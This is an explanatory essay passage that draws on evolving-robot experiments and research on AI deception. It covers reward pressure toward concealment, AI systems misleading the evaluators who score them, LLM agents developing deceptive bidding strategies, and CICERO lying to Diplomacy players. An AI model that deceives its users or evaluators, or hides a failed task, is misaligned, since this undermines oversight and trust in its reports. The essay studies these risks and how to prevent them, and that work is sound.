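The experiments support the premise about conflicting interests well, though "less informative" would be more accurate than "uninformative", since blue light was still somewhat useful after 500 generations. The premise also depends on the conflict, because robots with the same lamps and the same kind of controller evolved useful signals when they were clones or when the experimenters selected whole colonies.

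This premise applies to an AI system if informing somebody would lower the system's reward. In poker or a negotiation, it often would. A system that answers factual questions may have no conflict between informing people and earning reward if the people scoring it can check the answers. The conflict returns if they can't, for example when a system has failed at a task and would score better if nobody noticed.

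The robots could also turn off their lamps without losing any points. A chatbot earns its reward through the same text that gives information away, so it will usually score badly if it answers nothing. Pressure to conceal something may therefore lead it to give a selective or false answer, which the robots had little opportunity to do in their arena.

### Deception without a model of other minds

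The Lausanne robots are most useful as evidence for the premise about intentions. A single negative weight from the food input to the lamp is enough to hide the food. The network has only 33 weights, which is sometimes a reason to doubt comparisons with modern AI, but here it strengthens the case because it shows that concealment requires only a very simple network.

IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Learn Deceptive Behaviors from Squirrels*, an article about Arkin's later work, states that fooling someone requires imagining how they will interpret what you do. The next sentence adds that robots have nevertheless evolved the capacity to deceive each other. Those robots have no imagination, so deception does not always require it.

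Wagner and Arkin offer a way to reconcile the two. They argue that deception works only if the deceiver has specific knowledge of its target, but that this knowledge need not be explicit. Colour camouflage works only on predators that see colour, and would fail against a robot that sees infrared. A grasshopper knows nothing about its predators' eyesight, but its body was shaped by the eyesight of those that hunted its ancestors. In the same way, the robots evolved to turn off their lamps at the food because other robots approached blue light.

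In IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception*, the analyst Heather Roff reaches a similar conclusion without referring to the robots. Roff argues that an intention to deceive would require a theory of mind, an understanding of oneself and of what others want and are likely to do. Agents without one can still learn to hide resources or information, or to give false information. Roff separates acts of commission, such as sending misinformation, from those of omission, such as withholding information. Most of what the Lausanne robots did falls under omission.

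Recent definitions of AI deception also avoid intentions, but they require the victim to have false beliefs, and the robots had no beliefs. Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. They leave open whether the AI system has beliefs or goals. The survey *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025) derives its definition from the study of animal signals and likewise refers to false beliefs that benefit the system.

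A robot that follows blue light has no beliefs. The experiments can therefore show that a sender can deceive without intending to, but they provide little evidence about deceiving people, who can ask questions, compare sources and remember who misled them. The robots could only evolve to respond less to blue light, which took many generations.

### Is training a kind of selection?

Evolution and reinforcement learning both preserve whatever raised the score, whether or not the designers intended it. Evolution does this by keeping the best of many random variants, while reinforcement learning usually adjusts one network repeatedly to make the actions that led to high reward more likely.

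Most AI systems have no rivals that reproduce, but this weakens the comparison with the robots less than it seems to. A robot that kept its lamp off at the food rose in the ranking chiefly because its own score improved, not because the scores of its nine companions fell. Training a single robot to increase its own feeding time would favour the same change. Concealment could even be more complete without mutation, which kept reintroducing lit lamps at the food.

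Strategies can also spread without reproduction. In *The evolution of deception*, Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) simulated agents that could contribute to a common pool, which then grew and was shared equally. Deceivers pretended to contribute. Agents tended to copy whichever strategies earned more, and deception could destabilise cooperation even where institutions punished those who openly refused to contribute. Cooperation recovered when agents could investigate and punish deceivers case by case. However, the researchers included deception among the available strategies, so the simulation doesn't show how it arises.

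A more important difference is that the robots hid information from their competitors, who had no influence over which genomes survived. The Lausanne simulator counted the time steps each robot spent on the grey paper, and no robot could falsify that count. Much of the concern about AI is that a system will mislead the people or programs that score it. The digital organisms that played dead are a closer parallel, because they hid how fast they replicated from the test that decided whether they survived.

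*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models this second situation. Each AI program has a capability and a strategy for deceiving its evaluators, and the two contribute separately to its fitness, its success at producing successors:

total fitness = contribution of capability + contribution of deception

In a hypothetical example, a program that gains 8 from capability and 2 from deception beats an honest program that gains 9 from capability alone. Capability and deception evolve independently in the model, so selection drives both towards their maximum.

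The model's conclusions depend on its assumption that deception is rewarded. If evaluators used criteria that deception could not influence, deception would contribute nothing and the pressure towards it would disappear. The robot results also suggest that adding the two parts may be too simple. The robots benefited less from staying dark as concealment spread, so they settled at partial suppression. Evaluators who grow suspicious of an AI system's claims might reduce the benefit of false ones in a similar way, but only if they can recognise that something is wrong.

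*Evolving Deception* (2026) tests the premise more directly. Agents built on language models competed in a bidding game and revised themselves over repeated rounds. Under this competitive pressure, deceptive strategies emerged, intensified and became stable.

This is good evidence that pressure to win can increase deception in systems far more complex than the robots. It is also a hard test of honesty, because the agents were bidding against one another and could gain by misleading their rivals. It does not show how often the same thing happens when a system is trained to help its users.

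### Withholding, lying and learning from people

The conclusion that AI systems may become dishonest without anyone teaching them covers two different kinds of behaviour. The Lausanne robots learned to withhold information, whereas dishonesty in an AI system usually means stating something false. Selection against giving information away doesn't by itself produce false statements, and the robots' lamps, which could only be on or off, couldn't express them.

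Park and colleagues describe a case of actual lying. CICERO, Meta's system for playing the strategy game Diplomacy, negotiated with human players in ordinary language. Playing as France, it agreed with Germany to trick England, then promised to protect England. Another time, it told a player that it had been away for ten minutes because it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Meta had tried to prevent such lies by training CICERO on a "truthful" subset of its data and on messages that matched the moves it expected to make.

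Nobody meant to teach CICERO to lie, but it learned its language from people, who often lie in Diplomacy. Language models in general also learn from text that contains many lies. When such a system deceives someone, it is hard to tell how much of that behaviour came from reward and how much from the text it learned from. The robots started from random weights, so they are a much clearer example of behaviour that arises untaught, though what they learned was also much simpler.

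The experiments are just as relevant to preventing dishonesty. Park and colleagues write that it is "not so surprising" that systems become deceptive in environments that select for deception, and suggest that developers choose collaborative tasks over adversarial ones. The Lausanne results fit this advice. Selecting whole colonies led even unrelated robots to evolve useful signals, although the researchers never rewarded honesty itself.

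*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) is less hopeful about building honesty into AI systems. A mechanism might force a system to report only what it believes, but selection could then favour systems with convenient false beliefs, which they would report sincerely. The robot experiments cannot show whether this would happen, because the robots had no beliefs. Colony-level selection avoided the problem by changing which behaviour was favoured, and it worked because the experimenters had complete control over which genomes survived. AI developers have similar control over training, but much less over which systems succeed once they compete for users.
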